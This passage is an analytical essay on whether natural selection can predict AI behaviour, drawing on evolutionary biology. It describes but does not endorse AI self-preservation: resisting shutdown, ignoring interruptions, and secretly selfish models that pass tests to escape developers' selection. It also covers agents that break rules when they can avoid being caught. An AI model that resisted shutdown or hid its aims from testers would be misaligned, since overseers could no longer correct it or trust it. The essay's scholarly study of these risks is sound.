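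Small populations also produce fewer new variants. *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014) reviews models that calculate the speed of evolution by multiplying the rate at which variants arise by the chance that each takes over. For neutral variants, population size doesn't affect this speed, because a population ten times as large produces ten times as many variants but each is only a tenth as likely to take over. A helpful variant's chances hardly depend on size once the population is reasonably large, so a population ten times as large accumulates helpful changes about ten times as fast. These models assume that variants arise rarely enough to succeed or fail one at a time, and McCandlish and Stoltzfus warn that nobody knows how often that is true in nature.

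Even in a very large population, chance matters if a trait helps in some generations and hurts in others. In one of Kimura's examples, a variant that starts in 1% of the population is helpful on average, but its average advantage is only a tenth of the variance in that advantage, so it has about a 3% chance of taking over. An AI trait that appealed to customers one year and alarmed them the next might be similarly unlikely to take over.

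Okasha suggested separating selection from chance by comparing the number of offspring individuals leave with the number we would expect from their traits. Any departure from the expected number would be due to chance. Godfrey-Smith objected that an accident can also produce the expected number. Suppose we expect agents with some trait to leave 1.5 copies each because users like it. They might leave exactly 1.5 because a software fault started extra copies, even though users ignored them. We would need to know how the copies came about, which we can't learn from the totals.

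### Lasting without reproducing

A model that stays in service for an extra year leaves no offspring by doing so. Some philosophers and biologists think lasting longer can still count as a kind of evolutionary success. Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, made the case with Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah whose trunks all grow from one root system. The grove covers about 40 hectares, and groves like it can live for thousands of years or more (Arthur, 2026, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*). Old trunks die and new ones come up within 30 or 40 metres of existing ones. Trunks last longer where the soil is good and few animals graze, so the grove can gradually become denser in those places without having offspring.

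The biologist W. Ford Doolittle applied the idea to the whole living world. He was an early critic of the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its environment form a system that generally keeps the Earth suitable for life. Critics objected that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system, since there is only one Earth and it doesn't reproduce. Doolittle later argued that survival alone could be a form of selection, because whatever has lasted a long time is likely to have features that help it last.

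In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) support the Gaia hypothesis but regard the simplest version of this argument as almost a tautology. Suppose life began on 1,000 planets and still exists on ten. We should expect those ten to have had favourable conditions, but their survival doesn't explain how the conditions arose. They think the argument can explain more if the things that last also change over time, as the aspen clone Pando does.

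*Stability-based sorting* (Toman and Flegr, 2017) compares lasting and reproducing more systematically. Its title is the authors' name for the process in which stable things accumulate because unstable ones break up or turn into something else. This process needs no copying or inheritance. During a snowstorm, for example, durable snowflakes build up on the ground while fragile ones disappear, even though each flake forms independently.

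The snow on the ground doesn't affect which flakes fall next, so durable flakes never become more common among new arrivals. The same was true of the AI systems in the opening example, which engineers built from scratch each year, so the resisters' share levelled off. When successful things leave copies, the trait that made them successful also becomes more common among newcomers, and its share can keep rising.

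Copying matters even more when a trait requires several changes. Suppose each of five changes would make something last longer, and each appears independently in 1% of new arrivals. One in 10,000 arrivals will have any particular pair, and one in ten billion will have all five. With inheritance, the first change can spread through the population, and the second can then appear in an individual that already has the first. Toman and Flegr conclude that stability-based sorting can produce traits that need one or two changes, but is very unlikely to produce anything as complex as an eye.

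They think sorting is still important over long periods, because it can preserve traits that are disadvantageous in the short run. An animal that reproduced without a mate could pass on its genes twice as efficiently, so selection among individuals seems to work against sex. But lineages that give up sex may adapt too closely to present conditions and die out when those change. In mammals, embryos normally need genes from both a mother and a father to develop, which makes sex hard to lose. On this hypothesis, sex is common partly because the lineages that could easily lose it did so and went extinct. Okasha, however, thinks selection by survival can't produce interesting adaptations, and Godfrey-Smith calls it a "low-powered" Darwinian process.

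### Filtering and cumulative improvement

Arthur takes a distinction from the philosopher Karen Neander that helps with this disagreement. If beads of different sizes are poured through a stack of sieves, each finer than the one above, only the smallest beads reach the bottom. The finest sieve would have given the same result by itself, though each sieve may seem to improve on the last, and it can't produce a bead smaller than the smallest one poured in. Arthur puts Doolittle's simplest model, in which a fixed set of things gradually dies out, in this category.

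Starting with more beads helps surprisingly little. Suppose someone tries to find a particular phrase by choosing letters at random. A billion guesses should be enough for a phrase of about six letters. A billion people making a billion guesses each can expect to find a phrase of about twelve letters.

Cumulative selection keeps partial successes and builds on them. Richard Dawkins illustrated it with the phrase "methinks it is like a weasel", which has 23 letters. Arthur imagines a lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. If someone spins all the wheels once a second and must get every letter right at once, the expected wait is about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected wait is about ten minutes when the letters have to come right in a fixed order, and about a minute and a half when they can come right in any order.

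There is only one lock, and it doesn't reproduce. Arthur concludes that cumulative selection can happen to a single thing if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and changes don't undo earlier gains too quickly. Pando meets these conditions because new trunks grow near old ones. If new trunks could come up anywhere, a dense patch on good soil would not tend to stay dense as its trunks died.

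The lock also shows how much the result depends on retention. Suppose that on each spin, a correct wheel has a 1% chance of slipping and a wrong wheel has a 1 in 26 chance of landing on its correct letter. On average, about 18 of the 23 letters will be correct, and the whole phrase will appear about once in 200 spins. If the chance of slipping rises to 10%, the average falls to about six letters, and the whole phrase will appear about once in six trillion spins.

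This is a good argument that reproduction isn't strictly necessary, but the lock has advantages that real systems may lack. Each correct letter stays in place whether or not the others are right, whereas half of a useful mechanism may be useless. Arthur compares the harder problem to a word game in which the player turns HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time and every step has to be a real word. The player can go through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL, but other pairs of words may have no such route.

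The example also assumes that the lock can't break. A population can survive the loss of most of its failed variants, but a single system can't recover from a fatal change. If every spin had a 1% chance of destroying the lock, the lock would have about a 0.2% chance of lasting the ten minutes. Arthur acknowledges that his conditions assume the system survives its own variation.

The distinction affects what kind of AI trait a survival argument can predict. Suppose operators stopped building or changing AI systems and only switched some of them off. Eventually, every system still running might be one that resisted shutdown, but none would be better at resisting than the best system in the original batch. For resistance to become more sophisticated, new variants would have to keep appearing, and later versions would have to inherit the improvements that helped earlier ones survive.

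## From selection to a predicted trait

Even if AI systems inherit traits from earlier versions, and some leave more copies because of their traits, a forecaster still has to work out which trait will become common. Biologists face the same problem. They rarely doubt that selection affects organisms, but they often disagree about what it has produced.

### Selection of objects and selection for properties

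In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, Sober explained part of the difficulty with one of his son's toys. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a container with platforms at four levels. The holes are widest in the top platform and narrowest in the bottom one, so shaking the toy sends the smallest balls to the bottom. The smallest balls are all green, so the toy selects green balls. But they get through the holes because of their size, not their colour. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size.

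Size and colour both predict which of these balls will reach the bottom. If someone adds small red balls and large green ones, only size still predicts this. An observer who saw only the final arrangement couldn't tell which property to rely on.

The same can happen with AI systems. If developers keep the models that finish long tasks, and these models also tend to ignore interruptions, there is selection for finishing tasks but only selection of models that ignore interruptions. Ignoring interruptions will spread as long as the two traits go together, so a forecast that the next version will ignore interruptions may be right even if it names the wrong cause. The forecast will fail once someone learns to train models that finish their tasks and also stop when asked.

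### Spandrels

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of overlooking such by-products. Their 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, opens with the example of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Where two rounded arches meet at a right angle under a dome, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, whether or not they have a use for them. Artists filled the spandrels of St Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces to hold them.

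Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often reasoned like that visitor. They divided an animal into separate traits and proposed a benefit for each. If one proposal failed, they tried another, and they accepted a story because it was plausible. One example was *Tyrannosaurus*, whose tiny arms might have helped it get up from the ground. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that it used its arms for something. But the arms might have become small as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind legs, in which case their use doesn't explain their size.

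A by-product can also become useful later, as the spandrels did for the artists. So even good evidence that a trait helps its owner now isn't enough to show that selection for that benefit produced it.

### A wasp that digs or enters

Some biologists replied by making their stories precise enough to test. An optimality model lists an animal's options, what it gains and loses from each, and a measure of success, such as the number of eggs laid. The biologist calculates the best option and compares it with what animals do.

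Jane Brockmann, Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins built a model of this kind for the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female can dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Either way, she stocks it with insects called katydids and usually lays an egg there unless another wasp drives her out. Entering saves work, but the more often wasps do it, the more often they share a nest and fight over it.

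As an invented example, suppose digging is worth 1 and entering is worth 1.6 − 1.5x, where x is the share of nesting decisions in which a wasp enters. If x is 0.2, entering is worth 1.3, so wasps that enter more often do better and x rises. If x is 0.6, entering is worth 0.7, so x falls. The two options are worth the same when x is 0.4, so the model predicts that wasps will enter 40% of the time.

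A population could reach 40% if four wasps in ten always entered and the rest never did, or if every wasp entered four times in ten. Orzack and Sober (1994) argue in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* that only the second arrangement would show that individual wasps behave optimally. A female makes about 12 of these decisions in her six-week life, which is enough to distinguish the two. Only about one wasp in 500 would never enter if every wasp mixed at random, compared with six in ten if the wasps were of two fixed types.

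The real model passed both tests in a New Hampshire population. Its predictions closely matched the observed behaviour (chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large about four times in ten), and individual females didn't differ significantly in how they mixed the two options. But Brockmann and her colleagues had arrived at this model only after an earlier one failed. They also couldn't reconcile it with their data from Michigan, so it would have been wrong to extend the New Hampshire result to the whole species.

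### Direction and amount

Orzack and Sober separate three claims about a trait that biologists often run together:

1. Selection played some part in its evolution.
2. Selection was an important cause.
3. Selection is enough to explain the trait, and the trait is the best of the available options.

Sickle-cell disease shows how the second claim can be true when the third is false. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe illness. If people with no copy have 10% fewer children than people with one, and people with two have none, the gene settles at about 9% of all copies. Only about one newborn in six then has the best combination, which is one copy. Selection is strong, but parents who each have one copy pass that combination on to only half their children.

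Orzack and Sober examined hundreds of published tests of optimality models and found only two sets of studies that could distinguish the second claim from the third. One was the digger wasp study, and the other was on the proportion of sons and daughters in 12 strains of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. For most strains, the models correctly predicted the direction in which the proportion would change with circumstances, but not the amount. Research on fig wasps had a similar result, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*.

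The critics worried that biologists can always replace a failed model with another, which would make claims of optimality untestable. Orzack and Sober answer that stories about by-products and chance are just as easy to invent. They suggest tallying results across studies. If 45 of 50 well-designed studies found that the trait examined was optimal, they would accept that most non-molecular traits are optimal. Brandon and Rausher (2017), in *Testing Adaptationism*, consider both this definition of the hypothesis and the method of testing it seriously flawed. Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, objects that biologists seldom use an optimality model to claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. Often they want only to represent the part selection played.

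Forecasts about AI also vary in strength. The prediction that AI systems will become more inclined to resist shutdown requires selection to be an important cause, and the wasp studies suggest that a good model can often predict the direction of a change. The prediction that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility requires selection to reach an optimum, and biologists have much less evidence that predictions of that kind succeed.

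### Foxes bred for tameness

In both wasp studies, biologists chose a trait obviously connected to reproduction. It is harder to predict what else will change when selection favours one trait. In the best-known experiment on this, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia in 1959. Domestic animals of many species have white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, and Belyaev suspected that all of these came from selection for tameness. The genes that affect fear and aggression also help control hormones and early development, so he expected changes in them to have wide effects.

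*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that Belyaev began with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, experimenters offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it, and they scored its tameness when it was seven or eight months old. They didn't train the foxes. In later years they let only 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed.

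Animal breeders have a formula for how fast a trait should change under such a regime:

R = h²S.

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in one generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, breeding from the top 5% of males and 20% of females makes S about 1.7 standard deviations. Trut's group estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people, which gives an R of about 0.6 standard deviations. After three generations, the average fox would be tamer than about 96% of the original foxes.

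The foxes changed quickly. Those in Trut's top category, the "domesticated elite", whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the foxes by 1999.

To predict a change in a second trait, such as ear shape, a breeder also needs the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genes affect both traits. If the two are equally heritable and the correlation is 0.5, the second trait should change half as much as the first, each measured in its own standard deviations. If the correlation is zero, selection on the first trait won't change the second. The 35% figure for tameness gives no information about this correlation.

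Trut reported that white patches, floppy ears and curled tails began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations, though most remained rare. She thought inbreeding couldn't explain them, because the team had brought in foxes from other farms to limit it. She also pointed out that the new traits resembled those of other domestic animals, whereas random genetic disruption should have had different effects in different species.

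### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced Belyaev's animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Breeders there had deliberately selected for white markings. A photograph from 1922 shows a fur promoter holding a farm fox in his arms, and another old picture shows a Canadian fox with white patches and one floppy ear. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (Rando, Alexander and colleagues, including Trut, 2024) examined DNA inherited through the female line in 369 foxes from ten farm populations and found only types native to North America.

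Lord and colleagues say a trait counts as a by-product of selection for tameness only if it appeared or became much more common when that selection began, is more common in the selected population, and is more common among the tamer individuals in that population. They found no trait that met all three conditions. The table gives the frequencies they collected.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
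|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to rise | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The differences in white patches and curled tails are large, but there was only one population of each kind. A gene for white patches could have become common in the tame population by drift, because few foxes bred in each generation. If the same genes caused tameness and white patches, individual foxes with patches should tend to be tamer than those without, but Lord and colleagues found no study that showed this. In rats bred for tameness, white spotting and reduced fear weren't inherited together.

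Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points about the foxes' origins but think the three conditions are too strict because they exclude features found in nearly all domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, reply that tameness is the only trait domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it because people define domestic animals by it. They add that many comparisons use the wrong wild relative. For example, researchers compared the brains of domestic horses with those of Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses.

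Later work hasn't ended the dispute. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compares a small number of skulls and finds a greater difference between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected farmed ones, as Lord and colleagues would expect. *The domestication of the larynx* still treats the fox experiment as strong evidence that selection for tameness also changes other traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* accepts that domestic animals share a set of traits but attributes them to changes in reproduction.

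Belyaev's team got the trait it selected for, at about the speed a breeder would expect, but biologists still disagree about the side effects more than sixty years later. Several separate populations of tame foxes would have made it easier to tell whether selection or drift caused those effects, because drift is unlikely to produce the same ones in every population.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

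Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has that advantage. In the late 1980s he started 12 populations from nearly identical cells and kept them in identical conditions. Every day his team moves a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes six or seven generations. The team also freezes samples regularly, so it can compare later bacteria with their ancestors.

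Lenski measures fitness by making evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor, and it rose in all 12 populations. Anyone who predicted that the bacteria would get better at growing on glucose was right. Predictions of how long they would keep improving were less successful. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist might once have expected the bacteria to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations, but every population was still adapting after 61,500.

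The liquid also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on it. This gave the citrate users a large new supply of food, and they became dominant in their population. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 30 years none of the other 11 populations had begun to grow on citrate. *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate* (Leiby, Harcombe and Marx, 2012) reports that three of these had come to need it for their best growth on glucose, because it helped them obtain iron.

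The ability to eat citrate would have been useful in every flask, so its usefulness doesn't explain why only one population evolved it. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski looked for the reason in 2008 by restarting that population from frozen samples. Trillions of cells from the ancestor and from the first 15,000 generations produced no citrate users. Cells from later samples occasionally did, so some change by about generation 20,000 had made the ability more likely to evolve.

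The method of selection mattered too. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained bacteria that could use citrate in as few as 12 generations by selecting directly for growth on it. A forecaster who had seen only Lenski's flasks would have greatly overestimated how hard the ability was to evolve under direct selection.

### When evolution repeats itself

Gould thought that if we could "replay life's tape" from an early point, evolution would turn out differently, because each outcome depends on a long series of earlier events. Biologists call this dependence historical contingency. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that it can arise when a mutation's effect depends on which mutations came before. Suppose mutation B helps only in cells that already have A, while mutation C makes A harmful. A population that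 acquires A first can go on to acquire B, but one that acquires C first probably never will.

Contingent evolution can still be repeatable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that populations of starving bacteria evolved in very similar ways, even though the benefit of many mutations depended on which others had come first. If nearly every population acquires the same early mutation, the later ones that depend on it can be predictable too.

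In 2018 Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos reviewed laboratory experiments and studies of wild species to find out how often evolution repeats itself. They concluded that closely related lineages often evolve in similar ways, but that different outcomes become more likely as their histories diverge. Losos studies anole lizards. On each of the four largest Caribbean islands, these lizards have separately evolved long-legged forms that live low on tree trunks and short-legged forms that live on twigs. More distant relatives may meet the same need by different means. Woodpeckers dig insects out of wood with their beaks, but in Madagascar, which has no woodpeckers, a lemur called the aye-aye gnaws a hole and hooks the insects out with a long, thin finger.

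Leading AI models have similar designs and learn from much of the same text, so there is reason to expect similar results under similar selection. But companies also copy one another, so five companies' models sharing a trait don't count as five independent repetitions. Even Lenski's 12 populations support only a rough estimate of the chance of a rare event, because one success in 12 is statistically compatible with a chance per population of anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%.

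### What a selected animal wants

Even a correct prediction of behaviour does not establish what motivates it. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but few animals, if any, have reproduction as a goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe organisms as executors of adaptations rather than maximisers of fitness. An animal can't observe how many descendants an action will bring, but it can feel hunger, fear or attraction. Selection has favoured feelings and habits that led to reproduction in the places where its ancestors lived.

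The difference shows when circumstances change. A reed warbler feeds the begging chicks in its nest, which usually helps its own offspring survive. If a cuckoo chick hatches there and pushes out the others, the warbler feeds the cuckoo, even when it has grown much larger than the warbler. People enjoy sex and use contraception. Someone who assumed that warblers and people were trying to leave as many descendants as possible would not predict that warblers feed cuckoos or that people use contraception.

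Belyaev's foxes show how animals with different motives can pass the same test. A fox might let an experimenter stroke it because it is less easily frightened or because it likes people. Trut found signs of both. After 12 generations, the foxes' stress hormones had fallen to slightly more than half the usual level, and the elite foxes sought human contact. To help distinguish the two motives, we could put an unfamiliar machine in the cage instead of a person. A fox that was just less fearful should tolerate the machine too, while one that liked people but was otherwise timid should avoid it.

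If selection made AI systems harder to switch off, they could differ in why they resisted. One system might want to go on existing, while another might ignore requests to stop because it was so intent on finishing its task. Both would resist being switched off mid-task, but only the first would have a reason to resist once the task was done.

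## Are AI systems subject to natural selection?

Belyaev and Lenski knew that selection was acting on their foxes and bacteria, because they had arranged it. Nobody has arranged AI development as a selection experiment, so anyone who forecasts AI behaviour from natural selection first has to show that it applies. Hendrycks argues as follows:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, except in special circumstances that won't hold between AI systems and people.
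2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Therefore the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

### Lewontin's conditions applied to AI

Hendrycks supports the second premise by arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems will vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, even if developers train each one from scratch, because developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked. Some systems will spread more than others. Accuracy and low cost should help a system spread, but seeming more useful than it is might also help.

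Being hard to remove might also help an AI system survive. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so integrated into daily operations that deactivating it would be a nuisance. The owner is more likely to switch off the first. He also compares an agent that must never break the law with one that only has to avoid getting caught. He expects the second to do better because it has more options, but that depends on how well it judges the risks. If a violation has a 95% chance of gaining a company $10 million and a 5% chance of costing it $300 million, the company loses $5.5 million on average.

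We can easily grant that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but little follows from that. Hendrycks counts the retention condition as met if each generation resembles the last at all. But in the earlier Price equation example, a trait that gave agents 50% more copies still declined when only 60% of the copies kept it. In an appendix, Hendrycks adopts Godfrey-Smith's stricter recipe, which requires that the trait help cause its own spread and that inheritance be unbiased. For AI systems, though, he gives examples of how these requirements might be met rather than measurements.

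The conclusion also depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. His examples include a parasitic fluke that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it, and an AI system that takes over someone's job. A definition this broad makes the prediction that successful AI systems will be selfish fairly safe. It also makes the prediction less alarming, since a reliable translation program that puts translators out of work could make it true.

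Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness in this sense doesn't always lead to self-preservation or power-seeking. An agent might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring or sacrificing itself for close relatives. So even if selection makes AI systems selfish, predicting that they will resist shutdown requires a further argument that resisting spreads their information.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

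Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks examines the usual explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would make AI systems altruistic towards people.

One explanation is kinship. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping others spreads if

rb > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between an AI system and a person r is close to zero, so hardly any benefit would be large enough. Between exact copies of a model r is 1, and helping pays whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. If kin selection affects AI systems at all, it should make them favour one another.

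Selection among groups has a similar problem. A group whose members cooperate can beat one whose members don't, but Hendrycks expects groups made up entirely of AI systems to do better than groups that include people once people have nothing to add. He also points out that animals that cooperate within a group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders.

In reciprocity, an agent helps others because they will return the favour or because it wants a good reputation. This gives AI systems a reason to help people only while people have something to offer. People seldom cooperate with ravens, and Hendrycks thinks AI systems far more capable than us would have as little reason to cooperate with us.

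Some people hope that more intelligent systems will be more moral. Hendrycks replies that this requires moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for people, and that AI systems would choose to act on. He is more hopeful about training incentives, about something like an artificial conscience, and about institutions in which cooperative agents band together against exploiters.

The argument about reciprocity is weak for the near future. People currently supply electricity and chips, and they usually decide whether to make another copy of a system, so a system gains a lot by serving them. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity might make sense for AI systems about as capable as a person. His case that AI systems would lack altruism is therefore mainly about a later period, when they no longer need people. How companies copy models today is poor evidence about that period.

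### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a broad sense that includes deliberate breeding to show that natural selection applies to AI. His evidence that it produces selfishness comes from wild animals, which evolved through blind selection, so it can't be used to predict what breeders will produce.

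Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions even when people breed them, but owners often put down a dog that attacks people or don't let it breed. Aggression lowers a dog's fitness in that environment, and many breeds have become meek and obedient.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because companies decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, didn't arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

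Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Even well-meaning breeders can get something they didn't want. Before modern genetics, potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants because they couldn't see what was happening inside the plants they crossed. Boudry and Friederich use this example to show that people have long managed to breed things they don't understand, and that poor understanding alone doesn't make selection blind. But the example also shows that deliberate selection can spread a trait nobody chose.

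Hendrycks anticipated the objection, arguing that people who nominally control AI development often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive, so that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". For example, a manager who would prefer a safer model may still choose the one that keeps up with rivals.

This is a good reason not to assume that developers will select for what they want. But it still doesn't justify the inference from wild animals, because even a manager with no real choice is selecting for what customers, investors and regulators reward. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males because that lets them father more of their own, but a customer's preference for a cheaper or more accurate model doesn't lead to anything comparable. Whichever sense of "natural selection" we use, we need to know what customers, investors and regulators reward to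 predict what will spread.

*Real-World Robot Evolution* separates choosing robots from copying them when it classifies systems of evolving robots. People might choose the best robots while a machine builds their offspring, or engineers might build copies of whichever robots survive in some environment. Similarly, an AI company could automate the production of new models and still decide which ones to keep. It would lose control of selection only if it automated that decision too, or if systems could spread without its approval.

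### Hiding selfishness from the breeder

An AI system might work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them, which a dog can't do with its breeder. Hendrycks argues that selecting against selfishness will be difficult if selfish systems understand their situation and behave well during tests.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish and well-informed system would try to get around its own selection, but they object that the argument may be circular. A system hides its selfishness only if it is already selfish, so hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations in which systems became slightly more selfish each time without developers noticing and correcting it. Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect this.

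The circularity objection succeeds against the claim that deception explains where selfishness comes from. But selfishness might first arise some other way, perhaps through planning or as a by-product of training, and testing could then affect which kind of selfish system survives. Suppose that out of 100 models, 89 are cooperative, 10 are openly selfish and 1 is secretly selfish. A test removes 90% of the openly selfish models, 10% of the secretly selfish ones and none of the others. After two rounds, secretly selfish models make up about 89% of the remaining selfish models, up from 9% at the start, but still less than 1% of all remaining models.

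So testing can make the remaining selfishness harder to find without making selfishness more common. In this example, secretly selfish models would spread only if an advantage outside the test gave them at least 11% more copies per round than cooperative models. Someone who predicts that they will spread has to explain where that advantage would come from.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that copy themselves freely and compete for computing time and money. They say such systems have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. They borrow an extreme example from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagines millions of robots fighting in a walled jungle for control of a factory that lets the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich would expect AI systems that evolved in such conditions for many generations to seek dominance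 and resist being switched off. But they think highly intelligent systems might direct their own evolution, in which case selection would still not be blind.

### What developers actually select

The engineer Eric Drexler independently reached similar conclusions in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which examines what selection acts on in machine learning. Training favours weights that perform well on tasks, and researchers keep the model designs, training methods and data that produce useful models. Neither process directly rewards an individual system for lasting longer.

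An animal that dies before it breeds passes on no genes, so the need to survive shapes almost all of an animal's traits. In AI training, even a bad intermediate version of a model contributes to the next, because the algorithm uses its errors to adjust the weights. Drexler adds that it may be hard to say which individual is supposed to survive, because a single application may call up dozens of specialised models for brief tasks and have no lasting unified self.

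He concludes that AI systems will by default apply their intelligence to tasks people give them, without wanting to survive. One exception he makes is that language models learn from text by people who want to live and gain power, so they can imitate such people in some situations. He thinks this learned pattern is easier to change than an animal's basic drives. He also mentions reinforcement learning and economic pressure as possible sources of self-preserving behaviour.

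Drexler worries more about selection for pleasing people. Social media algorithms that maximise engagement can cause addiction and polarisation by doing what their developers selected them to do. An AI system could likewise give people what they seem to want while weakening their judgement.

Drexler's account undermines the argument that AI systems will want to survive because everything that evolves does. But a selection process can favour a trait without rewarding it directly, as in the earlier example of models that finish long tasks and also ignore interruptions. We therefore need to know which traits accompany good performance, as well as what developers are trying to improve.

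### A market of twenty agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) show how selection for one trait can change another. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 AI agents the same arithmetic problem. A typical problem was (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts a task.

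Each agent began with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it and chose one of the five most profitable agents as the parent of a replacement. The model then rewrote the parent's prompt with some variation.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran two kinds of market. In the first, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money on average. In the second, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they produced. An agent that used more than 100 tokens a round lost money. In a neutral condition without money, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each.

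| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens used, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although it didn't reward wrong answers, because the model does arithmetic better when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* using few tokens and selection *of* agents that got their sums wrong. The agents couldn't have planned this, because they never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds.

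The neutral condition helps separate selection from biased copying. Accuracy rose there too, perhaps because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance, however. Part of the improvement in the first market may have the same cause. Accuracy fell in the second market, which is better evidence of selection because it is the opposite of what happened in the neutral condition.

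The experiment has features of both breeding and blind selection. People set the payment rules, but no one chose which prompts to copy or wanted agents that were wrong nine times out of ten. Real customers would soon notice such a failure and change the rules, but they would find it much harder to correct a side effect they couldn't see. Pilgrim and colleagues designed the experiment to meet Lewontin's conditions, so it shows what selection can do to AI agents but not how strongly it acts on them in real markets.

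### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute about breeding continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller (who studies the evolution of viruses), Luc Steels (an AI researcher) and Eörs Szathmáry (a theoretical biologist) warned that AI systems may soon become capable of Darwinian evolution in their components, their ways of learning and the conditions in which people use them. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone controlling it.

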